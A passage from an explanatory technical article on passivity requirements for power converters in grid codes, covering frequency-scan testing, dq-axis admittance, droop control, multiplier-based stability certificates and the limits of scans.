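| Fingrid, Finland's grid operator | 0–47 Hz and 53–250 Hz | Connection requirement |

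NERC's 2023 specification is a white paper that recommends that transmission network owners put such specifications into their own connection requirements, although Huang and colleagues write that NERC "requires" passivity. Some operators have begun to adopt grid-forming rules. MISO, which runs the grid in the central United States, has specifications that will apply to all future batteries on its transmission network, according to pv magazine's *Deploy grid-forming batteries now to avoid costly infrastructure later, says ESIG* (2025). The UNIFI document has no legal force of its own, and the parties can agree to relax its criteria where local conditions or hardware limits prevent compliance.

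Finland's rules are binding. Fingrid's *Grid code specifications* explains that the national energy regulator confirmed the current codes in March 2025. They apply to new plants and to existing ones whose technical characteristics change. European countries had to adopt the railway standard by March 2026 and must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2028, but it does not apply to trains already in service.

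The railway arrangement also includes a duty to keep resonances out of the frequency range where converters may be active, but none of the three grid rules does, as Huang and colleagues summarise them. A converter that is passive from 53 to 250 Hz can still feed a resonance at 400 Hz. Something else must rule that out, such as enough damping in the network or a study of the particular site.

### Scanning a closed device

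An engineer can measure a converter's admittance without seeing its code. They connect the converter, or its compiled model, to a voltage source, add a small sine wave to the voltage at one frequency, and wait for the response to settle. The size and phase of the resulting current give the admittance at that frequency. Repeating this at many frequencies produces a frequency scan.

Trains draw single-phase current, so their admittance is one complex number per frequency, and a train is passive at frequencies where the phase of that number is within ±90 degrees. EN 50388-2 requires a measurement in most cases and accepts a simulation or a declaration of conformity in others. The draft requires no safety margin, on the grounds that the rule has proved tolerant of measurement errors in practice.

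Engineers describe the three voltages of a three-phase converter as one vector that turns 50 or 60 times per second. They measure it along two axes, d and q, that turn with it, so its d and q components are constant in normal operation. The admittance Y is then a 2×2 matrix, which takes two measurements at each frequency to determine. The converter is passive at frequencies where ½(Y + Yᴴ) has no negative eigenvalue.

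Testing each axis separately would miss some violations. Suppose a converter's only response to voltage changes is

i_d = 0,  i_q = −g·v_d

with g > 0. A change along either axis alone produces no power, but for v = (1, 1) the product v·i is −g. The converter is therefore not passive.

A scan with 100 frequencies, two directions and ten operating points takes 2,000 simulations, which a computer can run unattended. *Testing the Performance of Grid-Forming Resources* (2025), from the US industry group ESIG, combines such scans with tests in which the grid's voltage or phase suddenly jumps. NERC's tests simulate a battery that is discharging, charging or already at full power. *Grid forming functional specifications and verification tests* reports results from such tests on manufacturers' models. Finland also tests real plants. According to Modern Power Systems, a 30 MW battery at Valkeakoski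 was the first large one in the Nordic countries to pass Fingrid's grid-forming verification, which included simulations and field tests.

### Why converters are rarely passive at every frequency

At high frequencies the obstacle is computation time. Consider a converter that regulates its current i through an inductance L with a controller of gain K. If the controller acts after a delay T, small changes follow

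v = (jωL + K·e^(−jωT))·i

The real part of the bracket, K·cos(ωT), becomes negative above 1/(4T). With a delay of 150 microseconds, this simple converter is passive only up to about 1,670 Hz. The rules for public grids apply only to frequencies well below that, but the railway rule has no upper frequency limit, so makers may need a shorter delay or extra damping.

Near the grid frequency, a converter that holds its power constant is non-passive in one direction whenever it carries power, for all changes slow enough for its controls to follow. Suppose a grid-following converter exports a current I at voltage U, with the d axis along the voltage. If the voltage turns by a small angle δ, it changes by U·δ along the q axis. The PLL turns the exported current by the same angle, so the current flowing into the converter changes by −I·δ along that axis, and the conductance is −I/U. If the voltage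 instead rises along the d axis, the converter exports less current to keep its power constant, and the conductance is +I/U. When the converter charges a battery, the current reverses and the two signs swap, so the conductance is negative along the d axis instead.

A slow oscillation measured in the rotating axes appears on the wires near the grid's frequency. For example, a 2 Hz oscillation on a 50 Hz grid appears at 48 and 52 Hz. This probably explains why Fingrid leaves out the band from 47 to 53 Hz. Frequency ranges are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same axes, and Huang and colleagues do not specify which axes they use. If UNIFI's range, which starts at 4 Hz, refers to the rotating axes, it leaves out a similar band.

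Most grid-forming converters use droop control to share a load without communicating. It lowers a converter's frequency as its active power rises and its voltage as its reactive power rises. But voltage droop produces a response like i_q = −g·v_d, which failed the test above. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found a generic grid-forming converter non-passive around the grid's frequency, so few such converters may meet a rule that covers 0 to 300 Hz.

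### One multiplier for every device

Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Passivity Multipliers for Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates of Converter-Dominated Grids*, change the test instead of the converter. They multiply every current by the same frequency-dependent 2×2 matrix m before checking passivity. Each converter and each line must satisfy

½(m·Y + (m·Y)ᴴ) ≻ 0

at every frequency. If the grid could sustain an oscillation, the currents at every node would add up to zero, and so would the currents multiplied by m. The condition makes the corresponding sum of products with the voltages positive, so a sustained oscillation is impossible.

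To rule out growing oscillations as well, the proof gradually transforms a stable grid of passive lines into the real grid. An eigenvalue could become unstable along the way only by passing through a sustained oscillation, so the proof must rule those out at every step. If the transformation is a straight-line mix of the two grids, checking the endpoints is enough.

One multiplier that can help is a quarter turn, which replaces the current (i_d, i_q) with (−i_q, i_d). For the converter with i_q = −g·v_d, the product with the voltage becomes g·v_d², which is never negative. A lossless line of reactance X responds to slow changes with i_d = v_q/X and i_q = −v_d/X, so its product becomes |v|²/X. The quarter turn works for both because i_q has the opposite sign to v_d in each. For a lossless line it stops working above the grid's frequency, so an earlier method switched to ordinary passivity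 there.

That earlier multiplier certified active-power droop only up to about 0.6%, while practical settings range from 1% to 5%. Gorbunov and colleagues replaced it with a sixth-order filter and tuned its coefficients with an optimiser. On a two-bus system, the new multiplier certified most of the stable settings in the practical range. Converter makers do not have to change their software, because the multiplier is used only in the test.

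The larger test used the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model grid, with grid-forming converters at 1% droop. The paper's text lists ten converters, but its figures show eight. All 50 random placements were stable, which agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, since 50 successes are compatible with up to about 6% of placements being unstable. The certificate also has to cover the lines. The multiplier from the two-bus system covers lines with a single ratio of reactance to resistance, and the paper does not report a check of the lines in the 39-bus system.

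For converters whose internal design is not disclosed, Gorbunov and colleagues propose fitting a model to a frequency scan and tuning the multiplier on that model, but they have not tested this. An operator could publish the multiplier m in the grid code and let each maker check its own converter. However, the multiplier that the optimiser found leaves no margin. If a new type of converter fails the test and needs a different multiplier, every other maker has to repeat its check.

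### Comparing certificates on simulated grids

Huang and colleagues recommend starting with the passivity, small-phase and small-gain tests, which take little computation, and using the geometric tests only at frequencies where these fail. On their nine-bus grid, described earlier, they used this procedure to trace an oscillation to one converter, then cut its PLL bandwidth from 96.2 to 20 radians per second. An operator could find such a fault from outside the converter, but only the maker or owner can change the setting.

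The 68-bus grid had eleven grid-following converters, with the four grid-forming ones counted as part of the network. The small-gain test was enough below 12.5 Hz, and the small-phase test was enough above 15 Hz. Between those frequencies, two converters exceeded the gain limit but passed a geometric test. The other nine passed the small-gain test, which implies the geometric one, so all eleven passed the geometric test. In a simulation, all 15 converters settled after a brief 10% voltage dip.

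Another case study shows how a certificate can be wrong about the grid rather than the converter. Huang and colleagues derived limits on droop settings from three models of the power lines:

- The simplest model ignores the lines' own dynamics and assumes equal voltages everywhere. It accepts every positive setting.
- The second allows unequal voltages and only caps the reactive-power droop.
- The third includes the lines' dynamics and limits both kinds of droop, more tightly where lines are short.

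They then simulated three grid-forming converters on a detailed nonlinear grid. With settings that met the third set of limits, the grid was stable after a small increase in load. When one converter met only the second set, the grid became unstable, even though that converter would have passed rules based on the simpler line model.

The last study covers large disturbances. It uses dispatchable virtual oscillator control, a grid-forming method whose nonlinear equations are public. Each converter has a shortage of passivity, which the network's surplus must offset. The result depends on a controller angle φ, which should match the lines. When it does, the approximate formula gives shortages of 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75 for the three converters. With φ = 0, the shortages rise to 1.3, 1.5 and 1.0, and the network's surplus drops to about a tenth of what it was. When the voltage fell to half its normal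 value in simulation, the grid stayed stable with the matching angle but lost stability with φ = 0.

If the equilibrium is unique, this proof covers disturbances of any size. But it assumes that the lines and the converter's inner controls respond instantly, and the simpler droop limits were unsafe because they neglected the lines' dynamics. The proof's equations also include no current limit.

### What a scan leaves out

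Real converters have current limits. If a grid-forming converter holds a voltage of 1 behind a reactance of 0.2, both as fractions of rated values, and a fault halves the grid's voltage, the voltage difference would drive 2.5 times the rated current. If the hardware can supply only 1.2 times the rated current, a limiter caps it, and the admittance from the scan no longer describes the device. Even for small signals, a scan covers only the operating points tested. For example, the conductance −I/U is twice as large at full power as at half power.

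Software updates can also make a scan out of date. The railway draft treats a train with modified software as a new element if the change could affect the power system, and NERC says changing the controls of an existing plant calls for new studies. These rules depend on someone reporting the update, which is harder to ensure when manufacturers send updates wirelessly to large numbers of small devices.

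Learned control makes both problems worse. A neural controller with a hidden threshold, like the one that was passive for every input within ±2, would pass any scan that stayed below the threshold. A controller that keeps learning could also pass a scan at each fixed setting and still add energy while its parameters change. The railway criteria in EVS's *Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (2025), the Estonian edition, apply to "known phenomena and known technologies", so a maker of learned converters would need to offer more evidence than a scan.

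Operators have further reasons to keep full simulation studies. NERC recommends studying every grid-forming battery before connection, as with any other plant, because its effect depends on the particular grid. Unlike a passivity check, a simulation can include faults, current limits and protective switches, and can show whether the converter supports the grid's voltage and frequency as intended.

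Simulations cover only the events that someone chooses to simulate. Huang and colleagues write that engineers put great effort into reproducing oscillations after they happen but still largely cannot predict them. NERC recommends installing fault recorders before a grid-forming plant goes into service, which lets engineers assess how its controls perform in real disturbances.
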